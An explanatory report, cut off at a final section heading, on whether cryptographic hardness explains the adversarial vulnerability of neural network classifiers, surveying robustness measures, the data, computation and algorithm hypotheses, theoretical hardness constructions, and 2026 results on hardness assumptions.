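# Whether cryptographic hardness explains the adversarial vulnerability of real neural networks

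## Adversarial examples and the proposed reasons for them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal. The classifiers in this report are neural networks, functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of adversarial examples to papers by Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their co-workers, who found the problem independently. A decade of defences has reduced the vulnerability without removing it, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

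Since 2018 some theorists have proposed cryptographic hardness as the cause of adversarial examples. In their account, a network that resists small changes to its input might exist, and the training data might even contain enough information to identify it, but no computer could find it in a reasonable time. Rival explanations are that networks are trained on too little data or with methods that favour fragile solutions.

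Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly, and raised or lowered the numbers that make up the image by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The change was invisible to people, but GoogLeNet now labelled the picture a gibbon.

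For each number in the image, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising it would increase the network's loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. They then changed the number by a small fixed amount in the direction that increased the loss. The full change is ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss and ε the step size. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If every change pushes the total the same way, the total shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so steps of 0.007 shift the total by about 1,050 times the average size of a weight. Random steps of the same size would mostly cancel, so the attack depends on the choice of signs. This is why training on noisy images helps so little. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, networks trained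 on images with random noise added still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of attacked images.

### Measuring robustness

Researchers fix in advance a rule for what counts as a slight change. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, every number in the input may change, but none by more than ε. Under an ℓ2 limit, the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) may not exceed ε, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Theorists who work with strings of bits prefer Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by that amount produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7.

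Let h be the classifier, x an input with true label y, and z the change. Then

robust error of h = Pr [ some z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε gives h(x + z) ≠ y ]

where the probability runs over inputs drawn from the task. Robust accuracy is one minus this number: the share of inputs that h classifies correctly under the worst allowed change. A robust classifier is one whose robust accuracy is close to 1. The formula keeps the original label y, which assumes that a change within the limit never turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another. It does not require the change to be invisible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, stress that an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not people notice the alteration.

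The main practical defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and E for the average over examples. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs instead of the originals. The attack starts afresh at each training step because the network has changed. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the attack, which takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the input back within the limit whenever it goes outside. Their best CIFAR-10 network had 46 per cent accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

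A figure like that 46 per cent can be too high but not too low, because the attack only approximates the worst case and a better one may find changes that it missed. Brau and colleagues describe many defences that looked sound until someone tuned the attack. The alternative is a certificate, a proof that no change within a given radius alters the network's answer. One way to get a certificate is to build the network so that its scores can change at most L times as fast as its input (L here is the Lipschitz constant, not the loss). If the highest score then exceeds the second highest by M, no change with an ℓ2 length below M/(L√2) can alter the answer. With L = 1 and M = 1, that radius is about 0.71.

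Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and certifies out to ε. An input without a certificate may still be safe, so this figure can be too low but not too high. The true robust accuracy on a test set therefore lies between the certified figure and the attack-based one. Certified networks were small until recently. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained some with one to two billion weights.

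### Data, computation and cryptography

A computer learning a task can run short of data or of computation. The sample complexity of a task is the number of training examples from which some procedure with unlimited computing time could produce a good enough classifier with reasonable probability. If there are fewer examples than that, a situation called a data limit, they do not determine a robust classifier and no amount of computation will help.

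The second resource is computing time. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial in the input size n, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, an algorithm that needs n³ steps takes a million steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰. A computation limit holds when the examples determine a robust classifier but no efficient algorithm finds it.

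Cryptography supplies tasks that behave this way, provided its assumptions hold. The weakest of the usual assumptions is that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The textbook candidate is multiplying two large primes, because multiplication is easy and cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that any one-way function exists, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. If one does exist, cryptographers can use it to build a pseudorandom function, which has a short secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this function from a truly random one, even when given its outputs on many inputs that the algorithm selects.

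Suppose a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key labels each input 0 or 1, and a learner sees labelled examples. A wrong key agrees with each label about half the time, so every new example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong keys. After about 140 examples, only the right key is likely to be left, so the examples are enough to identify it. But a learner that tests every key must test about 3 × 10³⁸ of them. If the function is secure, no other method is much faster, because a learner that predicted new labels well could distinguish the function from a random one.

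### Four hypotheses, and a fifth

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, brought this distinction to adversarial examples. They listed four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classification algorithm might be vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists for the task.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
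3. A limited amount of data identifies a robust classifier, but finding it is computationally intractable.
4. An efficient algorithm could find one, and nobody has hit on the right algorithm yet.

They had some support for each hypothesis. For the claim that no robust classifier exists, they cited a model by Fawzi and colleagues in which a smooth function generates images from random noise and every classifier makes errors close to most inputs. For the data limit, they cited a task by Schmidt and colleagues that needs more examples to learn robustly than to learn at all. For the computation limit, they constructed a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense but hard for a broad class of algorithms to learn robustly. The search for better defences relies on the last hypothesis being true. The best defence they knew of, by Mądry and colleagues, had robust accuracy below 50 per cent on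 CIFAR-10, when ordinary accuracy had passed 95 per cent.

The hypothesis of a missing algorithm also includes the possibility that standard training is biased toward fragile solutions even when robust ones are attainable. Goodfellow and colleagues had already observed that ordinary training never requires the network to resist attack, so there is no particular reason to expect that it will.

Another possible reason is that a robust classifier might exist, and might even be easy to write down, but take too long to run. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* with a pseudorandom generator, an efficient procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. One class consists of random n-bit strings, and the other consists of the generator's outputs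 on seeds of n/2 bits. There are at most 2^(n/2) outputs among 2ⁿ strings, so a random string almost certainly differs from every output in more than a tenth of its bits. A classifier that labels a string as an output if it lies within n/20 bit flips of one is therefore correct on nearly all inputs, even after an attacker flips one bit in twenty. But applying this rule means searching through the outputs, and any efficient classifier that did better than chance would break the generator.

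In that example even ordinary classification is infeasible, whereas image networks can do it. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, supplied tasks where an efficient classifier does well on unaltered inputs and only the robust one is too slow to run. They also sorted the possibilities into five "worlds", but warned that the sorting is coarse because it uses polynomial time to represent what computers can do and a high fixed accuracy to represent success. This matters for real networks, which are often only partly robust. If a network reaches 50 per cent robust accuracy, a shortage of data could account for part of the shortfall and a poor algorithm for another part, so the hypotheses exclude each other only for a fixed task, perturbation limit and target accuracy.

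### Does a robust classifier exist?

Much of the evidence that robust classifiers exist for images comes from human vision. People recognise a panda with or without the perturbation, and Bubeck and colleagues count this as evidence against the first hypothesis, though they grant that humans make some errors. People also recognise images quickly, naming what is in a photograph in well under a second, which counts against the fifth possibility. Degwekar and colleagues therefore treat humans as efficient robust classifiers.

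Perturbations that don't fool people are limited evidence that human vision is robust, because they were designed against networks and nobody can run the same attack on a person. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, a 2023 review, explains that human answers vary from one showing to the next, depend on what came before, and provide no gradients. Experimenters have had to design images against networks and hope that they also fool people.

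Adversarial perturbations also affect human perception to some extent. Elsayed and colleagues built perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, changing each pixel value by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, and showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. People chose the wrong one of two animals or vegetables more often than when the same perturbation was turned upside down, a control that keeps the amount of disturbance but destroys its fit to the picture. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put this rise in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. Without a time limit, the perturbations generally did not change what people saw. Veerabadran and colleagues then let people look for as long as they liked at two versions of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a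 cat. With pixel changes of between 2 and 16, people favoured the version that networks rated more cat-like, but only by about 3 to 7 points over chance, and neither answer contradicted what the picture showed. This effect is much weaker than the effect on networks, which can be made to classify a panda as a gibbon.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports an effect on human classification that is harder to dismiss. The study used adversarially trained networks to design perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 30. About 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original image. People chose the experimenters' target category 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent expected by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Perturbations of the same length designed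 with ordinary networks had almost no effect.

But 30 is ten times the limit used to train those networks. The people may also not have made a mistake. If most observers at normal viewing times see a dog where there used to be a frog, the change may have turned the picture into one of a dog, in which case the limit was too large for the original label to stay correct. A similar doubt applies to small images, since *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people often misclassify attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. The human argument therefore works for photographs of ordinary size and the small limits usual in research, but it weakens as the limit grows. It also doesn't show how much data a robust classifier needs, since people learn to see from years of moving, three-dimensional experience and a network learns from still pictures.

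A second line of evidence does not rely on people. If two images of different classes lay within 2ε of each other, an attacker could move both to their midpoint, and no classifier could classify both correctly. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens by computing the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images with different labels in each of four datasets. The datasets included MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes).

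| Dataset | Usual limit ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Half the training distance, as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The last column matters most because it accounts for an attacker who can move both images. Any value above 1 leaves room for a robust classifier. SVHN has the smallest margin above 1, and its figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, which were duplicates with conflicting labels or mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet needed a similar clean-up. Such cases are rare in other datasets too. *OCCAM* (2024) counts 8 duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 ImageNet images and none in CIFAR-10.

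Yang and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes are separated. Suppose every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of any other class, and a classifier labels each input by the nearest class. Changing an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label doesn't change.

The proof needs the complete set of possible images in each class, but the table covers only images that somebody collected. Unseen images may lie closer together, though Yang and colleagues argue that such pairs must be rare, since none turn up between the test and training sets. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 on CIFAR-10 also means only that at least one of the 3,072 numbers in an image differs by that much, so the separation is less impressive than it may look. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that an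 image can satisfy the condition and still lie closer to an image from another class than to any from its own, so that copying the label of the nearest training image gives the wrong answer. The measurements make it unlikely that overlapping classes cause adversarial examples at the usual limits, but they don't show whether anyone can learn the robust classifier from the available images.

### What an explanation has to show

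The remaining candidates are data, computation and the choice of algorithm. A constructed task in which robust learning is intractable proves that a computation limit can cause adversarial vulnerability. Showing that it does so in an image classifier requires further evidence about photographs and the algorithms people train on them. Bubeck and colleagues accordingly conclude only that computational constraints could be the reason. Likewise, tasks in which robust learning provably needs more data show only that a lack of data can cause vulnerability. Both kinds of theorem also describe how the required computation or data grows with input size, whereas CIFAR-10 images have a fixed size of 3,072 numbers. Even a theorem about natural images would therefore need explicit constants to be very informative about a particular benchmark.

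The account based on many small steps adding up explains how an attack on a finished network succeeds, but not why training arrived at that network when, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, a large enough network can represent a robust function. The hypotheses about data, computation and algorithms address the question about training.

In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network classified about 93 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 44 per cent of attacked test images. The gap alone does not show the cause. There could be too little data, so that many networks fit the training images robustly and nothing in the data singles out one that also works on new images. Computation could also be the limit, if the data does single out such a network but efficient algorithms find only networks that memorise. Or the training method could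 have room for improvement. When Yang and colleagues added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, robust test accuracy under a variant of adversarial training called TRADES rose from 48.6 to 52.3 per cent with no new images. Dropout did not raise robust test accuracy under plain adversarial training.

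## Constructed tasks where robust learning is computationally hard

Theorists have designed artificial tasks for which they can prove, usually under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier. Experiments can't show this directly because nobody can run every efficient algorithm. In all of these tasks, a simple classifier is right on every unaltered input, but a small change to the input makes it wrong.

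### Gaussian data with hidden directions

Bubeck and colleagues introduced the earliest of these tasks in the paper that set out the four hypotheses. They restricted the learner to what Michael Kearns had named the statistical query model, rather than relying on cryptography. A learner in this model never sees individual examples. It picks a function that gives every input a number between 0 and 1, and receives the average of that function over each class, with an error of at most τ. For example, it could estimate how often the first pixel is brighter than the second in each class.

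Anyone with about T/τ² examples can answer T such queries, so the model describes learning from a data set's overall statistics. Most standard methods, including logistic regression and gradient descent, fall within the model because a gradient is an average over examples. Adversarial training does too, since the attack on each example depends only on that example and the current weights.

The construction relies on the fact that a few separate points, with the right weights, can match the mean, variance and many higher moments (the averages of x³, x⁴ and so on) of a normal (Gaussian) distribution. For example, the points −1 and 1 with equal weights have the same first three moments as the standard normal distribution (0, 1 and 0). So do the points −√3, 0 and √3 with weights 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The two sets share these moments even though every point of one is at least 0.73 from every point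 of the other. Bubeck and colleagues use larger sets of this kind, which match at least m moments and stay roughly 1/√m apart. They then blur each point with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/m.

An input consists of d numbers. The designer picks k perpendicular directions at random and keeps them secret. Along each secret direction, inputs of class 0 follow one of the blurred point sets and inputs of class 1 follow the other. Along every other direction, both classes are plain Gaussian noise. Someone who knows the directions can classify an input by measuring it along each one and checking which point set the values lie near. To fool this classifier, an attacker has to shift many of the k values by about 1/√m each, a total change of ℓ2 length about √(k/m). The proof allows k to exceed m by enough to make this length any chosen constant, or even a little less than √(log d). That is still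 small compared with the length of an input, which is about √d.

A learner that doesn't know the secret directions has to find them through queries. Unless a query happens to fit those directions, its average is almost the same for both classes, because the matched moments cancel the leading differences. The designer can choose among about 2^(d^c) nearly perpendicular sets of directions, for some constant c > 0, and each query tests only a tiny fraction of them, so the learner needs exponentially many queries. This holds even if τ is exponentially small, a precision that no data set of reasonable size could provide. With unlimited computation, the learner would need only a number of examples proportional to d.

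The task so far is hard even without an attacker, unlike image classification. Bubeck and colleagues therefore added a coordinate that reveals the label, which equals 0 in class 0 and a small value ρ in class 1. A learner can quickly find a linear classifier that uses this coordinate and makes no mistakes. But an attacker who may change the input by ρ can set the coordinate to 0 in both classes, which leaves the learner with the original hard task.

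For ℓ∞ limits, Bubeck and colleagues mix the coordinates using a fixed grid of plus and minus signs (a Hadamard transform). The clue then becomes a shift of size ρ in every input coordinate, much like the many small changes that led a classifier to label the panda a gibbon.

### An algorithm outside the statistical query model

The lower bound does not rule out algorithms that use exact relations between individual examples. The standard example is Gaussian elimination, a method for solving linear equations. It can efficiently learn parity functions, which output whether the sum of certain input bits is even or odd, but statistical query algorithms cannot. In 2018, the only known problems where such algorithms beat statistical queries involved linear equations over finite number systems. Bubeck and colleagues' task uses real numbers, and they wrote that an efficient algorithm for it would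 be a remarkable breakthrough.

*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik and colleagues, 2021) and *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) give efficient algorithms for closely related real-valued problems. Suppose there is one secret direction v, and v·x is a whole number for every example x. Any d + 1 examples in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = 0, whose coefficients the learner can compute. The unknown whole numbers v·x₁, v·x₂, … must satisfy the same relation. The lattice-reduction algorithm LLL, which looks for short whole-number solutions, can find them. The learner can then solve ordinary linear equations for v.

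This attack works only if the values are almost exactly whole numbers or points in some other known set. LLL finds solutions that may be longer than the shortest one by a factor exponential in d, so the noise must be exponentially small for the right solution to stand out. Diakonikolas and Kane's theorem requires noise below about 2^(−d), or even less when the point set is large. The noise in Bubeck and colleagues' task is too large for the attack to work. Its standard deviation is 1/m, where m is a small power of d. With d = 1,000 and m = 10, that is 0.1, while the attack would need less than about 10⁻³⁰¹.

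The lower bound also depends on the blurring. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that bounds of this type do not apply to distributions on exact points. Without noise, the task would lose its proof of hardness, and the version with a single secret direction would be easy. Diakonikolas and Kane also mention that later work derived the hardness of some related problems from lattice problems used in cryptography. This evidence does not depend on the statistical query model. It remains a conjecture that Bubeck and colleagues' own task is hard for all efficient algorithms.

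### A generator whose key is a factorisation

Later in 2018, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that is hard for every efficient algorithm if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. As in their example of a robust classifier that takes too long to run, the two classes are random strings and a pseudorandom generator's outputs. But this generator has a trapdoor, a secret that lets its holder tell the two classes apart efficiently.

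Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub devised the generator. It repeatedly squares a number modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. For example, if N is 77 (7 × 11) and the starting number is 4, the squares are 16, 25, 9 and 4. In Degwekar and colleagues' version, the generator outputs one bit for each square except the last, 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and then the last square in full. The output in this example is 0, 1, 1 and the number 4.

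Someone who knows the primes can run this backwards. Modulo 77, the number 4 has the square roots 2, 9, 68 and 75, and only 9 is also a square. The same step leads from 9 to 25 and from 25 to 16. These values are odd, odd and even, which agrees with the output bits. A random string almost never passes this check, because each bit agrees only half the time. For a large N, nobody knows an efficient way to take these square roots without the primes. The proof relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which says that no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo N from certain non-squares without the primes. Anyone who could factor N would break this assumption.

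Adding a bit that gives the label to the front of each input makes ordinary classification trivial. The number of examples needed to determine the key is proportional to its length in bits. Bubeck and colleagues stated that, with the key, an efficient classifier can tolerate changes comparable in size to the inputs.

Degwekar and colleagues found a gap in that last claim. The classifier that tolerates such large changes is again the slow search for a nearby generator output. The efficient check with the primes needs the exact final value. If an attacker flips one bit to change the final 4 to a 5, the check fails because 5 is not a square modulo 77.

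The key-holder can try to undo the flips by testing every possibility. A string of 10,000 bits has 10,000 possible single flips and about 50 million pairs, but about 3 × 10³³ sets of ten. Known efficient robust classifiers for this task therefore tolerate only a constant number of flipped bits, however long the string. Improving on this looks difficult, because even if the final value is missing and all the other bits are intact, nobody knows how to use the primes to recognise the generator's output. Degwekar and colleagues note that adding an error-correcting code would repair the construction.

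### A keyed function inside an error-correcting code

Their own main task uses such a code from the start, and assumes only that one-way functions exist. An error-correcting code stores a message with enough redundancy that a decoder can recover it after some bits have changed. Let F be a pseudorandom function with secret key k, which turns a string x into one bit. The inputs are

class 0: (0, Encode(x, F(x)))

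class 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − F(x)))

for random x. The bit in front is the label. The encoded part contains x and one further bit, which is the correct value of F(x) in class 0 and the wrong value in class 1.

A toy version fits on one line. Let x have two bits, and let the code repeat each message bit five times, so that an input has 1 + 15 = 16 bits. Suppose the key sets F(00) = 1, F(01) = 0, F(10) = 0 and F(11) = 1. For x = 10, the two classes look like this:

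| Input | Label bit | First bit of x | Second bit of x | Keyed bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0 | 11111 | 00000 | 00000 |
| Class 1 | 1 | 11111 | 00000 | 11111 |
| Class 1 after the attack | 0 | 11011 | 00000 | 11111 |

The easy classifier outputs the label bit and is always right on unaltered inputs. An attacker may flip up to two of the 16 bits. In the last row, the attacker has used one flip to set the label bit to 0 and the other to damage the first block, so the easy classifier wrongly outputs 0.

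The key-holder ignores the label bit and takes a majority vote in each block, which gives 1, 0 and 1. So x is 10 and the keyed bit is 1. Since F(10) = 0, the keyed bit is wrong, and the input belongs to class 1. Two flips cannot overturn the majority in a five-bit block, so this classifier withstands every allowed attack, although three flips in the same block could defeat it.

A learner without the key can take the same majority votes, because the code is public. It recovers x = 10 and the stored bit 1, but it still needs F(10). In the toy version, it could look for a training example with the same x, because x has only four possible values. If x has 127 bits, there are about 1.7 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a new input will almost certainly contain an x that was not in the training data. The learner then has to predict a pseudorandom function at a new point, which is infeasible without the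 key.

Five-fold repetition guarantees protection against only two flips, however long the message, so the full construction uses a better code, which encodes n bits as m bits, where m is a constant multiple of n, and corrects up to m/8 flips. Other codes come close to m/4. The attacker needs to flip only the label bit, and uses the same attack against every learner without looking at the trained classifier. After this attack, any efficiently learned classifier has accuracy at most negligibly above 50 per cent.

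Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty comes from the pseudorandom function F, not the perturbations. Without the label bit, the unaltered task would be just as hard. Even after seeing many examples, a learner cannot produce a valid new one, because it would need the value of F at a new x. Its success on unaltered inputs therefore reflects very little knowledge of the data.

### Parity with noise

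Another construction by Degwekar and colleagues avoids this weakness but requires a stronger assumption. Its inputs are 8n bits long. A set of parity checks defines the two classes, and each check requires the sum of certain bits to be even. Strings in class 0 pass all the checks, and strings in class 1 are such strings with every bit flipped.

There is no separate label bit. A learner can work out all the checks from unaltered examples by Gaussian elimination. It can then classify every unaltered input and generate new inputs of either class, so it has fully learned the unaltered data.

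But a typical check involves about half of the bits, so a few random flips make each check pass or fail almost at random. Telling the classes apart after such flips is a form of learning parity with noise. In the standard version of that problem, an algorithm must distinguish random bits from answers to random parity questions about a secret string, where a few of the answers are wrong. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can do this when the share of wrong answers is around 1/√n.

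The designer builds in a trapdoor of n sparse parity checks. Each check involves an odd number of bits, at most √n/3, and each bit appears in at most √n/3 checks. Flipping √n bits therefore changes the outcome of at most √n × √n/3 = n/3 checks. After such an attack, at most a third of the checks fail for an input from class 0. For an input from class 1, all of them fail before the attack, because flipping an odd number of bits changes a parity, so at least two thirds still fail afterwards. The key-holder can therefore tell the classes apart by counting failures. The learner knows the dense checks, and the sparse checks are combinations of these, but the learner has no efficient way to find the right combinations.

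With n = 10,000, an input has 80,000 bits and the key-holder can tolerate 100 flips. The attack in the proof flips 31 bits at random positions. A learner could guess 60,000 positions that the attack left unchanged and reconstruct the rest from the checks. The guess is right only if all 31 flips lie in the remaining quarter, which has a chance of about 1 in 4³¹, or 1 in 5 × 10¹⁸, and each attempt requires solving a large system of equations. The number of attempts grows roughly as 4^(√n/3), which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than 2ⁿ.

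Degwekar and colleagues give a parallel version based on learning with errors, a problem from lattice cryptography. This version replaces bits with integers modulo q, and bit flips with small additions. They consider both versions more natural than the one with a pseudorandom function, because people studied noisy codewords long before robust classifiers, though they admit this is subjective.

### When no efficient robust classifier exists

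In the tasks so far, a robust classifier can run quickly with the key. Degwekar and colleagues construct a task with no fast robust classifier by replacing F with a function g that no efficient algorithm can compute better than by guessing, even with advice prepared in advance. The label bit still makes unaltered inputs easy to classify, but after the attack a classifier has to compute g(x), which takes a great deal of time.

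This version requires no unproven assumption, because there are far more functions than short programs, so a randomly chosen function almost certainly has the required property. However, nobody can generate the examples efficiently, since that also involves computing g. A one-way permutation f, a one-way function that rearranges the strings of a given length, solves this problem. The designer picks a random z and encodes f(z) together with one bit of information about z that f(z) hides from efficient algorithms. The designer can make such a pair easily, but checking one requires inverting f.

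### Starting from any hard learning problem

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof from an even weaker assumption. It starts with any problem that is hard to learn in the ordinary PAC ("probably approximately correct") sense, which requires a learner to find, with high probability, a classifier with a small error rate. The construction repeats each of the n input bits 2k + 1 times and adds the correct label as a last bit. An attacker may flip k bits.

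If an efficient algorithm could learn the new task robustly, someone could use it to learn the original problem. They would take labelled examples of the original problem, repeat the bits, add the labels and run the robust learner. To classify a new input, they would repeat its bits and put an arbitrary value in the label position. A wrong value there is a single flip, which a robust classifier must tolerate, so the answer is still right. Since the original problem is hard, no such robust learner exists.

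The argument also works if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses, provided the original problem is hard for such a learner. Hard learning problems exist if one-way functions do, but researchers do not expect the reverse to hold, so this assumption is slightly weaker than Degwekar and colleagues'. With repetition, the attacker may flip only about one bit in 2n, and Gourdeau and colleagues suggest more efficient codes to raise that share.

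Each construction combines an already hard problem with an easy clue to the label that a small perturbation destroys. In most of them the clue is a coordinate that reveals the label, while in the tasks built on parity or lattices it is the exact linear structure of clean data. An error-correcting code, or wide spacing between the classes, ensures that the attacker can destroy the clue but not the other information that determines the label.

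| Hard problem underneath | Assumption | Change that a robust classifier tolerates | What is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden directions in Gaussian data | None, but the proof covers only statistical queries | ℓ2 length up to almost √(log d), for inputs of length about √d | Learning a robust classifier |
| Recognising Blum–Blum–Shub outputs | Quadratic residuosity, which requires factoring to be hard | A constant number of flipped bits | Learning a robust classifier |
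| Predicting a pseudorandom function | One-way functions exist | An eighth of the encoded bits | Learning a robust classifier |
| Parity with noise | Hard at an error rate of about 1/√n | √n flips among 8n bits | Learning a robust classifier |
| Learning with errors, m numbers modulo q | Hard for random matrices | A change of q/(4m) in every number | Learning a robust classifier |
| Computing a function that is hard on average | None, if the examples may be slow to generate | An eighth of the encoded bits, by a slow classifier only | Running a robust classifier |
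| Any hard PAC problem on n bits | That problem is hard | k flips among (2k + 1)n + 1 bits | Learning a robust classifier |

### The state of the hardness assumptions

Several hardness assumptions in computer science failed or weakened in late 2026, and AI systems found most of the new algorithms. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation has since appeared. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. It held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. The new algorithms take 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

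The constructions assume much less about running time than the hypothesis did. They need every algorithm's running time to grow faster than any polynomial, which a running time of 2^o(n) can still do. For example, an algorithm taking 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis, but with n = 10,000 it would still need about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10⁸ for one that takes n². A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would prove P = NP and break all the cryptographic constructions. An efficient method for inverting one-way functions on typical inputs would also break them all, even if 3-SAT stayed hard in its worst cases.

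The refutation does limit how hard a one-way function can be to invert. If a circuit of s logic gates computes the function, an attacker can write the inversion as a 3-SAT problem with roughly s variables, which the new algorithm solves in 2^o(s) steps. Functions with very small circuits may therefore need longer keys than previously thought. This would shrink the gap between ordinary and robust learning in the constructions, but not to a polynomial one.

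*Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026) uses the method behind the refutation to prove that a deterministic algorithm can factor N in fewer steps than any fixed power of N. The previous bound was about N^(1/5). But randomized methods such as the number field sieve were already believed to be at least as fast as the new bound, which is still far from polynomial in the number of digits. The result therefore doesn't weaken quadratic residuosity against ordinary computers. A large quantum computer would break it by factoring N in polynomial time with Shor's algorithm, so the Blum–Blum–Shub task is hard only if "efficient" excludes such machines.

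*Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that an AI found a quantum algorithm that solves Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, structured versions of learning with errors, in quasi-polynomial time. That is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. For example, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰ when n = 1,024. The result is more serious for cryptographers than for these constructions. The structured versions use matrices with a repeating pattern, which keeps cryptographic keys short, whereas Degwekar and colleagues use completely random matrices. Aaronson writes that this generic version is apparently still unbroken.

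*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) also presents a derivation of a possible attack that would run on ordinary computers. ChatGPT wrote the derivation at Smart's prompting. It depends on a theorem from the preprints on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and covers binary secrets with limited noise, with extensions to unstructured matrices. The attack would reduce the exponent only by a factor that grows like the square root of a logarithm, so solving the problem would still take superpolynomial time. Smart presents the work as a mathematical exposition and does not claim that the attack is practical.

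For parity with noise, the best algorithms that Degwekar and colleagues listed in 2019 take about 2^(n/log n) steps with a similar number of examples, or 2^(n/log log n) steps with polynomially many. These figures are for general error rates. At the low rate that the robust-learning task uses, guessing the undamaged positions is much faster, as the example with 31 flips shows. The assumption is therefore weaker than exponential hardness, which the task doesn't need. None of the new algorithms for 3-SAT, factoring or structured lattices solves parity with noise in polynomial time.

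Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, writes that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the US National Security Agency to advise an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. He adds that, as far as he can tell, nobody has "cracked" current encryption. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Papers Find Theoretical Weakness in Some Post-Quantum Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published lattice work does not provide a way to break RSA, the main cryptosystem based on factoring, with 2,048-bit keys. If the unpublished findings include a fast factoring method, the Blum–Blum–Shub task would no longer be hard, but the task built on a pseudorandom function would remain hard as long as any one-way function exists.

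## Whether the hardness carries over to natural data

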